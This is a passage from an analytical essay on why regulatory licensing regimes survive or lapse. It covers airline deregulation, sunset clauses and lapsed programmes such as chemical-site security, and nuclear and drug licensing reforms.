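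Crashes also renew support for safety licences, as high fares never did for the CAB. A crash kills many people at once, and investigators publish the cause. In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Congress responded by raising the flying experience that most new airline co-pilots need from 250 hours to 1,500. Both Colgan pilots already had more than 1,500 hours, so the new requirement would not have disqualified either of them. Public anger about a visible harm can make a licence stricter without making it better at preventing that harm.

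Visible harm also does not guarantee that a regime stays strict between disasters. The licence requirement for aircraft remained secure throughout, but the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety checking on the 737 MAX, which made the checking less independent. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total, and Congress tightened the FAA's supervision in 2020.

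Support for safety licensing survived a long quiet period. Between the Colgan Air crash in 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash on that scale, and Congress did not dismantle the system. Accidents abroad probably helped maintain support, as did the airlines' interest in keeping passengers' trust. A regime that prevents a harm nobody has yet seen would have less of both advantages.

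### Why Congress did not bring the old licences back

Deregulation could have been temporary. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several major American reforms after they passed and found that some were soon undone. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks, but Congress then added new ones. A 1996 law was meant to move farmers away from crop subsidies, but Congress began giving them emergency payments in 1998 and restored price-linked subsidies in 2002.

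Patashnik argues that a reform is more likely to last if businesses make investments that depend on it, and if it breaks up the groups that supported the old policy. Airline deregulation did both. The CAB had awarded routes that often followed the railways. Once airlines could choose their own routes, they almost immediately built networks around hubs, the large airports where passengers change planes. They also developed computer reservation systems and loyalty programmes. Many of these investments would have lost much of their value if a new board had started assigning routes, so even airlines that had opposed the 1978 Act gained reasons to keep it.

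The old alliance broke up as well. Braniff stopped flying in 1982, and Eastern and Pan Am followed in 1991. Southwest, which the old rules had confined to Texas, was worth $10.5 billion by 2007, nearly twice as much as either American or United. In trucking, almost all the new jobs went to non-union drivers, and the Teamsters lost a large part of their membership. With the CAB gone, no officials were left whose careers depended on controlling fares. Farmers, by contrast, still had the same land, crops and associations after the 1996 law, and could go back to Congress together.

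Deregulation lasted without being universally popular. *Summary of the Papers* noted in 1989 that almost all economists had favoured it but that the flying public was unenthusiastic about the results. Passengers did pay less, and Bailey cites an estimate that fares in 2005 were about 30% lower than they would have been under the CAB's formula. But passengers are no better organised than the fireworks customers who each save $1, so they are unlikely to have protected the reform.

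Airline deregulation is still disputed. Sitaraman (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the industry needs new rules to make it more competitive and resilient. After the collapse of Spirit Airlines, a low-cost carrier, the International Center for Law & Economics told the House that government causes most of the limits on competition, and that Congress should remove them before adding new rules.

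Veto points are a simpler explanation for why the 1978 Act has lasted, since bringing back the CAB would take a new law and probably 60 votes in the Senate. They may also explain part of Patashnik's contrast with farming. Congress has to renew farm programmes every few years, which gives farmers regular chances to win back subsidies, while supporters of airline regulation have no such renewal to use. Patashnik's account adds a reason why so few senators have tried to restore the CAB. Many represent states with a hub airport, and the airlines, airport workers and local businesses that depend on the hub would have a great deal to lose if a board in Washington could move its flights elsewhere.

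## What sunset clauses do to a regime's chances

Farmers get regular chances to win back subsidies because Congress gives its farm laws an end date, or sunset clause. Such a clause changes the reversion point, the rule that applies if legislators do nothing. For example, if parliament does nothing, dealers still need a licence under a permanent Fireworks Act, but if the Act expires in December, they can store any quantity of fireworks from January.

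*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) describes a debate in the first Congress over whether a tax on imports should expire. Some members saw no need for an end date, since a later Congress could repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry replied that, without an end date, the president or a single house could block the repeal. James Madison also wanted an end date, and his side won.

### Who needs the 60 votes

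If the licensing law that passed the Senate with 62 votes is permanent, it survives as long as 41 senators support it. If it expires after five years, renewing it takes 60 votes, so it can lose only two supporters. With 41 to 59 supporters, the law therefore survives only if it is permanent.

In 1994 Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years. In March 2004, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the ban, but the larger bill containing the extension then failed, and the ban expired that September. If the ban had been permanent, those 52 senators would have been more than enough to stop its repeal.

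An end date also gives a hostile president more power. A president can't repeal a permanent licensing law alone, but can veto the renewal of an expiring one, and its supporters then need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. The leaders of either chamber can also block renewal by never scheduling a vote.

An end date hardly changes how many votes a law needs to survive if a simple majority decides. In a chamber of 101 members, opponents need 51 votes to repeal a law without an end date, and supporters need 51 to renew a law with one. The government still has to find time for the renewal, but it will do so if a lapse would be bad enough. The legal basis of Britain's armed forces expires every five years, and Parliament keeps renewing it.

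### Small risks add up

A regime with a sunset clause has to win repeatedly. Suppose it has a 90% chance of renewal every five years. Its chance of surviving four renewals is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. Small differences in the chance of renewal become large ones over time:

| Chance of each renewal | Survives 4 renewals (20 years) | Survives 20 renewals (100 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 82% |
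| 95% | 81% | 36% |
| 90% | 66% | 12% |
| 80% | 41% | 1% |

In Freitas-Groff's study of close referendums, just under 80% of the proposals that narrowly passed were in place a century later. A regime that came up for renewal every five years would need nearly a 99% chance of renewal each time to be as likely to last a century. The comparison is rough, since the referendums covered many kinds of state policy.

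The calculation assumes that every renewal has the same chance of success, that each outcome is independent of the others, and that a lapsed regime never returns. None of these is quite true. Suppose half of all regimes are certain to be renewed and the other half have an 80% chance each time. The average chance at the first renewal is still 90%, but about 70% of the regimes survive four renewals, and those that have survived three have a 93% chance at the fourth. The average rises only because many of the weaker regimes have already lapsed.

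A single regime's chances may also improve as licence holders organise, or fall as people forget the disaster that led to the law. And the calculation counts every renewal as survival, even if the regime's supporters had to weaken it to get the votes.

### The rule underneath the expiring one

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on the permanent policy that would apply if the temporary one expired, and on whether certain key legislators can accept a return to it, rather than on the temporary policy itself.

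The fireworks example from Krehbiel's model shows why. Senator 41 wants a distance of 30 metres, the middle of the chamber wants 40 and senator 60 wants 60. Suppose a temporary law requires 55 metres, and no distance rule applies once it expires. A new law needs the votes of senators 41 to 100. Senator 41 prefers any distance up to 60 metres to no rule at all, so the senators in the middle can get the 40 metres they want. The regime survives, but the required distance falls from 55 metres to 40. A permanent law requiring 55 metres would have remained unchanged, because 55 lies inside the gridlock interval.

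Now suppose that an older, permanent law requires 35 metres and applies again once the temporary one expires. Senator 41 prefers 35 metres to any longer distance, so he or she blocks every attempt to keep the stricter rule. A strict temporary regime may therefore be less likely to be renewed if a weak law would replace it than if no law would, because the weak law makes a lapse tolerable.

In the model, legislators vote on a renewal whenever enough of them want it. Real legislatures sometimes run out of time, or their leaders have other priorities.

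### Why founders accept an end date

Adding an end date can help supporters pass a law, because opponents who would block a permanent law may let a temporary one through. Gersen thinks temporary laws are probably easier to pass, but he describes the evidence as anecdotal.

His method for valuing a law can show when its backers should accept an end date to improve its chance of passing. He adds up the law's yearly benefits to its backers, giving less weight to later years. If each year counts for 90% as much as the year before, a permanent law that nobody repeals is worth 10 times its first-year benefit. A five-year law that nobody renews is worth only 4.1 times that benefit, but if it has a 90% chance of renewal each time it expires, it is worth about 8.7 times. The end date then lowers the law's value to its backers by only 13%. If the permanent law had a 50% chance of passing, they should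 therefore prefer the five-year law if its chance were above 57%.

Backers who care about the distant future lose more from a sunset clause. If they value each year 98% as much as the one before, the same end date removes nearly half the law's value to them. A group that wants protection against a danger that may be decades away should therefore demand more in return for accepting a sunset clause than a politician who wants to show results before the next election.

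Sunset clauses may also lead to better laws. Gersen recommends them particularly for newly recognised risks, when information is scarce and a recent disaster makes the danger look larger than it is. An end date makes legislators reconsider the law when they have more evidence and the public is calmer. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress set an end date for parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded police and surveillance powers. Congress debated renewal intensely and first extended the provisions for only three months. It renewed most of them in March 2006.

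Kysar (2011) doubts that sunset clauses tend to give legislators better information or more flexibility. Gersen himself concedes that legislators may examine a bill less carefully because they know it will expire. If the original decision was right, reviewing it at expiry adds little and gives opponents a chance to end a good law. But in *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar accepts that the objections are weaker for emergency and experimental laws than for laws that Congress made temporary to satisfy its budget rules. So Kysar and Gersen disagree less about a licensing law for a new and poorly understood danger than about a tax cut.

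A review is only useful if someone collects evidence before it takes place. If the Fireworks Board recorded fires, near misses and the cost of sprinklers for five years, parliament could judge whether 100 metres was too much. Without those records, legislators would repeat the original argument using the same evidence.

### What renewals cost

Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding by arguing that each renewal would draw public attention to the question of keeping an army, which was meant to protect the public from a dangerous one. But if Freitas-Groff is right that many policies last because people stop paying attention to them, a sunset clause removes one of a licensing regime's best protections.

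An end date saves supporters some effort between renewals. As Gersen points out, opponents of a three-year law have little reason to campaign for repeal in the second year, when they could block the renewal with less effort in the third. But they may treat a ten-year law as permanent until its last few years. Even short laws are sometimes repealed early, as when Congress repealed the five-year Bankruptcy Act of 1800 after three years.

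At each renewal, interested groups have to lobby again, and legislators can collect campaign money from them again. Gersen notes that a series of short deals may be worth more to legislators than one long one. The American tax credit for business research, for example, began in 1981 as a temporary measure. Congress extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015, and companies that relied on it had to keep lobbying throughout. In a licensing regime, repeated renewals favour firms that can afford a permanent office in the capital over families living near a warehouse.

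Renewals also let a few people demand something unrelated. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, was about to expire. Dan Patrick, who presided over the state Senate, wanted laws on property taxes and on which bathrooms transgender people could use. He held back a bill that would have kept the board open, and the governor had to call a special session. The legislature renewed the board in that session but didn't pass the bathroom law.

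Uncertainty about whether a law will be renewed can also discourage investment. A tax credit for American wind power lapsed three times between 1999 and 2003, and by the industry's figures new construction fell by 73% to 93% in the year after each lapse. Part of each fall came from developers rushing to finish before the deadline, so the credit's effect was smaller than the figures suggest. A warehouse owner under an expiring Fireworks Act has a similar reason to put off installing sprinklers that may last 30 years, because the law requiring them may be gone in two.

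### Export licences without an export law

American companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to export certain goods with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced machine tools. The Export Administration Act of 1979 provided the legal basis for these licences, and Congress gave it an end date. The Act lapsed several times from 1983 onwards, and the longest lapse, which began in August 2001, lasted almost 17 years.

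Exporters still needed licences because President George W. Bush declared a national emergency and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets presidents restrict foreign trade in an emergency, to keep the old regulations in force. The emergency would have ended without yearly renewal, but Bush, Obama and Trump all renewed it.

The substitute was weaker than the original. In the early years of the lapse, before Congress raised the limit in the emergency law, the maximum civil fine was about a tenth of what the 1979 Act had allowed for the most serious violations. Commerce Department investigators lost police powers the Act had given them and had to work as deputised US marshals. The president could also have ended the regime by taking no action.

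In September 2001 the Senate passed a new export bill by 85 votes to 14, so lack of support doesn't explain the lapse. The House never passed the bill. Members disagreed about how to balance trade against security, and the emergency power removed the pressure to agree on a new statute because it kept the licensing regime running.

In August 2018, Congress finally passed the Export Control Reform Act, which has no end date, as part of the annual defence bill. By then many legislators wanted stricter limits on technology going to China. The licensing system had survived long enough to benefit from this new support.

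### A programme that lapsed after a vote of 409 to 1

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards had no such substitute. Under this programme, which began in 2007, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decided which chemical sites were attractive targets for terrorists, and those sites needed its approval for their security plans. A plant could keep operating while officials reviewed its plan, so this wasn't quite a licensing regime, but the department could order a plant that ignored the rules to close.

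Congress first authorised the CFATS programme in a 2006 spending bill, with a three-year limit, and for several years extended it through further spending bills. Companies couldn't tell whether the rules would last long enough to justify new fences and cameras. In 2014 Congress gave the programme its own statute with a longer term, which made planning easier, but renewal no longer came automatically with the annual budget. HSToday's *Three-Year CFATS Reauthorization Signed Just Before DHS Program Was Set to Expire* describes how close the 2020 renewal came to failing. President Trump signed it one day before the deadline.

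In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend CFATS for another two years. According to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023), Senator Rand Paul then blocked quick passage in the Senate just before its summer break, and the program's authority expired.

Paul blocked the bill without having 41 votes. The Senate passes most uncontroversial bills by unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse. The bill's supporters could then have overruled him with 60 votes, but that procedure can take several days of debating time, which leaders prefer to save for more prominent bills. If the law had been permanent, one senator's objection would have made no difference. An end date is therefore more dangerous to a regime than the 60-vote threshold suggests, because even a regime with overwhelming support may lapse if Senate leaders won't set aside several days to renew it.

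More than three years later, the programme had still not returned. According to GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, about 3,200 high-risk sites now decide for themselves what security they need. DHS says it can no longer inspect them under the old rules, make them report their chemicals or require them to follow their security plans.

Plants have lost a service they wanted. The government used to check about 500,000 workers and visitors against its list of suspected terrorists, and it found 13 who were on it. Companies can't do this themselves because they have no access to the list. The checks cost the government about $500,000 a year. GAO recommended that the department offer the checks voluntarily, but the department rejected the recommendation.

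A long lapse also makes a regime harder to restore. At first the programme's staff stayed in their jobs, and Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that about 100 inspectors had moved to a voluntary programme. But between September 2024 and September 2025, the number of active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52. That fall followed wider staff cuts at the agency and wasn't directly caused by the lapse, but there were no longer any required inspections to protect the jobs. The agency also no longer keeps its old inspection data in a form that auditors can easily review. If Congress renewed the authority now, officials would have to rebuild much of the programme.

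Industry groups and police organisations have supported its return, and 3E, a company that advises on chemical rules, describes an attempt by Representative Laurel Lee to add it to the annual defence bill. By contrast, Congress renewed the Environmental Protection Agency's power to charge companies fees for reviewing chemicals. National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that the extension, part of a bill to keep the government funded, lasts until 11 December 2026. Legislators had considered changing the underlying chemicals law but put that off as the midterm elections approached, leaving their disagreement unresolved.

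### Reviews that rarely close a licensing board

From 1976, American states passed general sunset laws, which set end dates for many agencies and licensing boards and required a review before each date. Campaigners hoped this would close boards that served no purpose. Reviews usually take place every four to twelve years, according to *Sunset Legislation in the States*. Legislative staff or state auditors examine the board and recommend that legislators keep it, change it or let it expire.

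The results disappointed the campaigners. Thornton and Timmons count about 36 states that have passed sunset laws since the 1970s, of which about half later repealed or suspended them. Reviews took a lot of time and money, and they rarely recommended an end to licensing. When they did, legislators usually ignored them. Hawaii's auditor recommended at least three times that the state stop regulating barbers and beauty workers, and each time the legislature voted to continue. Maryland's reviewers recommended ending licences for foresters in 1982, 1992 and 2012, without success.

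A few sunset reviews did lead to repeal. Colorado ended its funeral directors' licence in 1981 and its egg candlers' licence in 1994, both after reviews. But egg candlers were already declining in number, and their employers had their own reasons to check eggs. Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who guessed in 1982 that sunset laws had abolished only trivial rules that would have gone anyway.

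These boards survived partly because the closing date gave their licence holders a deadline to organise around. A Hawaiian barber who might not notice one repeal bill among hundreds is unlikely to miss the year the board is due to close. The barbers also needed only a simple majority of legislators to keep the board, as in most states. A review may also strengthen a board, since its members can afterwards say that state auditors examined it and found it useful.

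Sunset reviews can be useful to legislators even when no board closes. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes them as a bargaining tool for influencing boards that would otherwise listen mainly to the governor or to interest groups. A board that faces closure in two years has good reason to respond to legislators. This reduces bureaucratic drift but exposes the board to coalitional drift, the trade-off that Horn and Shepsle described.

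A sunset clause can put a regime at risk by accident. In 2019 Texas legislators disagreed about whether to merge the board that licenses plumbers with another agency, and their session ended without a bill to continue the board. The state's plumbing licence law was due to expire that September. Plumbers protested, and the governor used his disaster powers to keep the board open, arguing that Texas needed qualified plumbers to recover from Hurricane Harvey. The legislature renewed the board in 2021. As with export licences, an emergency power kept the regime in force until legislators could agree.

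### An expiring ban on safety rules

A sunset clause can also set an end date for a ban on regulation, so that a regime becomes stricter if legislators do nothing. Companies that launch people into space need a licence from the FAA, which checks the danger to people on the ground. In 2004 Congress barred the FAA for eight years from writing most rules to protect the people on board. The ban was meant to let a young industry learn before regulators settled on a design. The FAA could still act on a feature that had killed or seriously injured someone, and passengers had to accept the risks in writing.

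The ban was set to last eight years but has lasted more than twenty. Congress extended it in 2012 and again in 2015, a year after a Virgin Galactic spacecraft broke up during a test flight over California, killing one of the pilots. Congress passed several shorter extensions in 2023 and 2024, then in May 2024 extended the ban until January 2028. Many of the extensions were part of larger bills that also kept the FAA or the rest of the government running.

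Supporters of the ban can reasonably argue that regulators still have little to learn from because few people have flown, though an industry can make that argument for as long as it stays small. The ban has lasted because space companies want it and track each expiry date closely, while future passengers, who might want protection, are few and unorganised. A temporary block on state AI laws, such as the one the House passed and the Senate rejected in 2025, could last in the same way.

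Even if the ban on regulation lapsed, spacecraft would not need a safety certificate the next day. The FAA would first have to write rules, which takes years, and the industry could lobby against them. Companies would therefore have time to get the ban restored if it lapsed by accident, whereas a licensing requirement can end immediately if Congress accidentally lets it lapse.

### Expiry dates for energy rules

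In April 2025 President Trump ordered named energy and environmental agencies to attach expiry dates to their regulations by 30 September, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Final Rules to Sunset Certain Energy Regulations* (2025). Existing rules on energy production would expire after a year unless the agency asked for comments on their costs and benefits and then extended them, for up to five years at a time. The order exempted permitting regimes authorised by statute, so it threatened the details of many licensing systems more than the requirement to hold a licence.

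Unlike a sunset clause in a statute, the order let an agency extend its own rules without a vote in Congress. Extending thousands of rules would take a lot of staff time, but a minority of senators could not block it. Whether a rule survived would depend on the agency's leaders, and so increasingly on the president.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity and gas, applied the order narrowly. Gibson Dunn's *In Response to Executive Order, FERC Phases Out 53 Regulations* (2025) reports that the agency chose only 53 rules, which it considered outdated, seldom used or duplicative. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Streamlines Rules with Sunset Provisions* (2025) says the change meant "not much" for two types of filing. FERC (2025) expected little opposition and used a fast procedure meant for uncontroversial changes, but it had to withdraw part of the measure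 in December 2025.

The remaining rules were due to expire on 5 December 2026. In early November, Chemical Facility Security News' *FERC Sends 'Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting' Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported that the commission had sent a further final rule to the White House budget office for review, and suggested that its purpose was probably to extend some of the deadlines. At FERC, at least, an order that could have put entire bodies of regulation at risk was mostly being used to remove old rules.

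An earlier attempt got no further. In January 2021, in the last days of Trump's first term, the health department adopted a rule under which most of its regulations would expire unless officials reviewed them in time. The Biden administration delayed the rule and then withdrew it. If an expiry scheme rests on executive action alone, a new administration can cancel it before the first rules expire.

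### What decides whether a regime survives its end date

The 60-vote rule makes renewal difficult, but it doesn't explain the two longest lapses. A new export law won 85 votes in the Senate, and only one member of the House opposed the chemical programme. Both regimes lapsed because legislators ran out of time or disagreed about details. The rule matters more for a regime whose support has weakened, as with the ban on semi-automatic weapons, and least where a simple majority can renew.

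When legislators lack time to renew a regime separately, the best remedy is to attach the renewal to a bill that must pass. Legislators who object to one small programme will seldom shut down the government or leave soldiers unpaid to stop it. But such bills tend to preserve a regime without updating it, and supporters of every other stalled measure want theirs included too. The chemical programme's supporters have not managed to get its renewal into such a bill since 2023.

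A substitute legal power is more reliable in the short term, because an official can use it alone on the day the statute expires, but few regimes have one. Emergency powers over foreign trade are unusually broad, and it is much less clear that a president could use an emergency law to make domestic companies obtain licences. A regime that one president keeps alive with such a power also depends on the next president to continue it.

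Organised users help most when a lapse would stop them from working. Chemical companies supported their programme, but they could make and sell chemicals without it, and some probably saved money when it lapsed. Doctors in Texas had more to lose, because without a board nobody could have issued or renewed their licences. Drug companies are in a similar position to the doctors, because reviews of new medicines are paid for by fees that Congress has to renew every five years.

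The most useful choice for a law's drafters may therefore be which part of it expires. If the whole Fireworks Act ends on the same day, dealers can simply wait for it to lapse. If the ban on unlicensed storage is permanent and only the Board's power to issue licences expires, dealers can't open new stores after that until parliament acts, so they will lobby for renewal. In a Senate that needs 60 votes to pass a bill, 41 senators could then block repeal of the ban. But the same 41 could also refuse to renew the Board's power, which would prohibit new stores altogether. That gives dealers a good reason to oppose such a design from the start.

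## Rewriting the statute: nuclear power, medicines and embryo research

Legislators who are unhappy with a licensing regime can keep the requirement for permission but change the agency that grants it, the test that applicants must pass, the time the agency may take or the source of its money. In the fireworks case, parliament might still require dealers to hold a licence but move licensing to the fire service, give officials 60 days to decide and make dealers pay for inspections.

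A rewrite can pass where repeal would fail because a senator who won't accept having no rule may accept a looser one, as Krehbiel's model showed. It can also attract supporters who had no part in the original law. The danger is that the new law may still require an application but give officials no real power to refuse it.

### How nuclear power lost its friends and kept its licence

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let American companies own nuclear reactors for the first time, if they had a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission was also responsible for promoting nuclear power. Its allies all wanted reactors built. They were reactor manufacturers, electricity companies, nuclear scientists and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a group of senators and representatives who controlled nearly all nuclear legislation. In 1957, when private insurers would not cover a large accident,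 Congress capped the companies' liability.

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe this alliance in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) as a policy monopoly, in which a small group made the decisions and outsiders did not interfere because they shared the group's optimism about nuclear power. Baumgartner and Jones tracked the tone of magazine articles and congressional hearings, and found that both had turned critical well before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Experts had begun to disagree in public, and in 1972 some of the commission's own scientists questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work. Opponents took the dispute to courts, state governments and other congressional committees, where the industry had less support.

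The collapse of the alliance made the licence stricter. Critics could now use hearings and lawsuits to delay a plant, so they had no reason to want the licence abolished. The companies could hardly ask to abolish it while the public doubted that reactors were safe. Electricity companies eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, although stricter licensing was only one cause. Growth in electricity demand also slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made large plants hard to finance. Baumgartner and Jones explain why regulation tightened better than they explain how much it contributed to the industry's decline.

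Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Licensing went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), while research and promotion went to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy three years later. Critics got a regulator with no duty to promote reactors, which also helped companies because the public had more reason to trust their licences. The NRC took over the old commission's safety rules and much of its staff.

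### One licence instead of two

A company still had to get a construction permit before it started building and an operating licence when the plant was nearly finished, and opponents could demand a hearing each time. A company that borrowed $5 billion at 10% interest to build a plant would have spent almost all of it by the second hearing, and each year of delay would add another $500 million in interest. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost more than $5 billion and never entered commercial operation, largely because state and local officials refused to take part in its evacuation plan.

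In 1989 the NRC created a combined licence for construction and operation, and Congress wrote it into law in 1992. The commission now settles the main safety questions before building begins, though the safety test has hardly changed. Opponents can get another hearing before the plant starts up only if they can show that it doesn't meet the criteria in its licence. Changing a design costs less before construction than after, but opponents have to raise most of their objections before they can see the builder's mistakes.

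The combined licence didn't revive the industry by itself. The NRC issued the first ones in 2012, for reactors at two sites. Two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, mainly because of construction problems. The owners of the other project, in South Carolina, abandoned it in 2017.

By 2024 nuclear power had a new coalition of supporters, including Democrats who wanted low-carbon electricity, Republicans who wanted secure energy supplies, start-ups with designs for small reactors, and technology companies that needed power for their data centres. That year the ADVANCE Act passed the House by 393 votes to 13 and the Senate by 88 to 2. It cut the hourly fees for companies seeking to license advanced reactors and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that licensing should be efficient and should not unnecessarily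 limit nuclear power. This moved the commission some way back towards the promotional role that Congress had removed from nuclear regulation in 1974, but companies still needed a licence, and the commission still had to find that a reactor was safe.

### The 2025 order and its deadlines

President Trump cited the ADVANCE Act when he signed Executive Order 14300 in May 2025, but his order went much further. In the text, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), he blamed the NRC for the industry's stagnation. Only two of the reactors approved since 1978 had entered commercial operation, compared with 133 completed reactors approved in the previous 24 years. This comparison leaves out weaker demand and the trouble companies had building the reactors the NRC did approve.

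The order required the NRC to propose a complete revision of its regulations within nine months and finish it within 18, by 23 November 2026. It set a limit of 18 months for final decisions on new reactors and 12 months for decisions on keeping old ones running. To enforce these limits, the NRC was to cap the total hourly fees it charges each applicant, so that it would earn nothing extra from a review that overran. The order also called for staff cuts, although the teams that license new reactors could grow.

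The NRC assumes that any dose of radiation carries some risk and that half the dose carries half the risk, so it asks plants to reduce exposure even below the legal limits where this is reasonable. The order's most far-reaching demand was that the commission reconsider both the assumption and the practice. If the NRC adopted a dose below which it treated the risk as zero, companies could save money on shielding and procedures. The change would be sound if such low doses are harmless, but this is very hard to establish because any extra cancers would be too few to distinguish from the many that occur anyway.

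In March 2026 officials expected to meet the November deadline, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, had told Reuters that the work would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026). The table shows how far the main rules had progressed. Its 2027 dates are the commission's plans at the start of September, collected in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

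| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Hearings that the NRC must hold even if nobody objects | Final, April 2026 |
| Fees, including fixed caps | Final, June 2026 |
| Use of earlier Energy or War Department safety reviews | Final, October 2026 |
| Hearings requested by opponents | Final, November 2026 |
| Security | Planned for January 2027 |
| Microreactors (very small reactors) | Planned for January 2027 |
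| Environmental reviews | Planned for February 2027 |
| Radiation protection | Planned for February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Planned for February 2027 |

Part 53, a separate framework for licensing new kinds of reactor, became final in March 2026, but it was not part of the order. By its deadline, the commission had finished many of the procedural rules but not yet the rules that would most change how safe a reactor has to be. Missing the deadline carried no legal penalty, since the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

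The next president could cancel the order with a signature, but reversing a final rule would require a new rulemaking. If the remaining rules appear in early 2027, they will also be too old by January 2029 for a new Congress to cancel them quickly under the Congressional Review Act. The NRC could therefore miss the president's deadline by months without making the new rules easier to undo.

The November rule on hearings shows how much the details can change as a rule is developed. Opponents of a reactor can still request a hearing, and showing that they are affected is no harder than before. The NRC dropped plans to limit representation by non-lawyers and to make opponents argue their whole case before it had agreed to hear them. But the rule speeds up the hearings. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the commission expects the most complex ones to finish within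 about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six.

The NRC is also narrowing the work of its outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which has examined reactor designs since the 1950s. Under a rule published in November 2026, the committee would stop reviewing applications to extend a plant's licence unless the commission asked it to. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The commission can't abolish the committee, because Congress created it by statute.

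People disagree about whether the NRC can still refuse a powerful applicant. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, complained in September 2026 that the commission had become less independent, partly because it must now send its rules to the White House for approval. Nieh, the current chairman, rejected this and told Reuters that his staff would take longer than 18 months if safety required it. He may well mean it, but his assurance offers limited protection because the president can now probably dismiss commissioners at will.

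Staffing is a more immediate problem. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the NRC was losing its most experienced people and replacing them with interns and fellows. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

### Reactors approved outside the commission

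The Department of Energy has begun to authorise privately developed reactors that have no NRC licence, but only for testing. A companion order in May 2025 asked it to approve at least three and set a goal for each to reach criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) by 4 July 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that four had done so by the deadline. The second, in Utah, was the first department-authorised reactor built outside a national laboratory. A fifth followed in Texas in August, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026).

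These were physics experiments that produced almost no power. The Atomic Energy Act doesn't allow the department to license commercial reactors, as the Washington Examiner's *First reactor in Trump pilot program hits milestone* (2026) explains. The department can authorise only reactors it controls or has substantial contracts for. A company that wants to sell electricity to the public still needs a licence from the NRC. The Army has its own programme and in August 2026 awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies for microreactors at military bases, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

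Some companies have tried to avoid the commission altogether. Last Energy, which designs small reactors, joined Texas and Utah in a lawsuit arguing that some small reactors don't need an NRC licence. Camacho (2025), in *NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors*, reported that many in the industry feared the suit would succeed. If it did, states would probably regulate these reactors instead, and a company selling the same reactor nationwide could face a different regulator in each state. A judge paused the case in mid-2025 while the two sides looked for a settlement, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Lawsuit challenging NRC’s SMR licensing paused until September* (2025).

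Last Energy also joined the Department of Energy's programme. Its test reactor in Texas has the same full-size core as the 20-megawatt model it plans to sell, according to Freedom Bunker, so the department's safety review covers much of the commercial design. *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, a rule that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission completed in October 2026, lets companies use the department's earlier work in their licence applications. They have to show how that work meets the commission's requirements and account for any change in the design, site or hazards.

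The executive order had asked the NRC to go further, by looking only at new risks and not revisiting any that the Energy or Defense Department had already dealt with. The final rule leaves the commission free to examine everything, and the NRC added wording to make clear that its safety standards had not changed. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, told the commission that the other departments tolerate different risks and that some of their data may be secret. Supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and several reactor companies, had found the old process slow and expensive. They had a point, since the NRC took almost 42 months to review one small reactor design from NuScale.

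The new route partly reverses the split of 1974. The Department of Energy promotes nuclear power and has publicly celebrated each reactor that met the president's deadline, yet it also decides whether those reactors are safe to test. The rule allows NRC reviewers to check the department's analysis in full, but a reviewer with too many applications will be tempted to accept it without doing so.

### Medicines and the fees that pay for reviews

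Since 1938, American drug companies have had to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new medicine. Congress introduced the requirement after a poisonous liquid antibiotic killed about 100 people. Under the 1938 law, a company could normally start selling after 60 days if the agency didn't object, even if no reviewer had had time to read the application.

That changed in 1962 because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence of safety. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices, but his reform bill had stalled. When newspapers reported how close the country had come to disaster, Congress passed a version of it unanimously. Companies now had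 to wait for the FDA's approval and prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The efficacy requirement had little to do with the scandal, because thalidomide was effective as a sedative.

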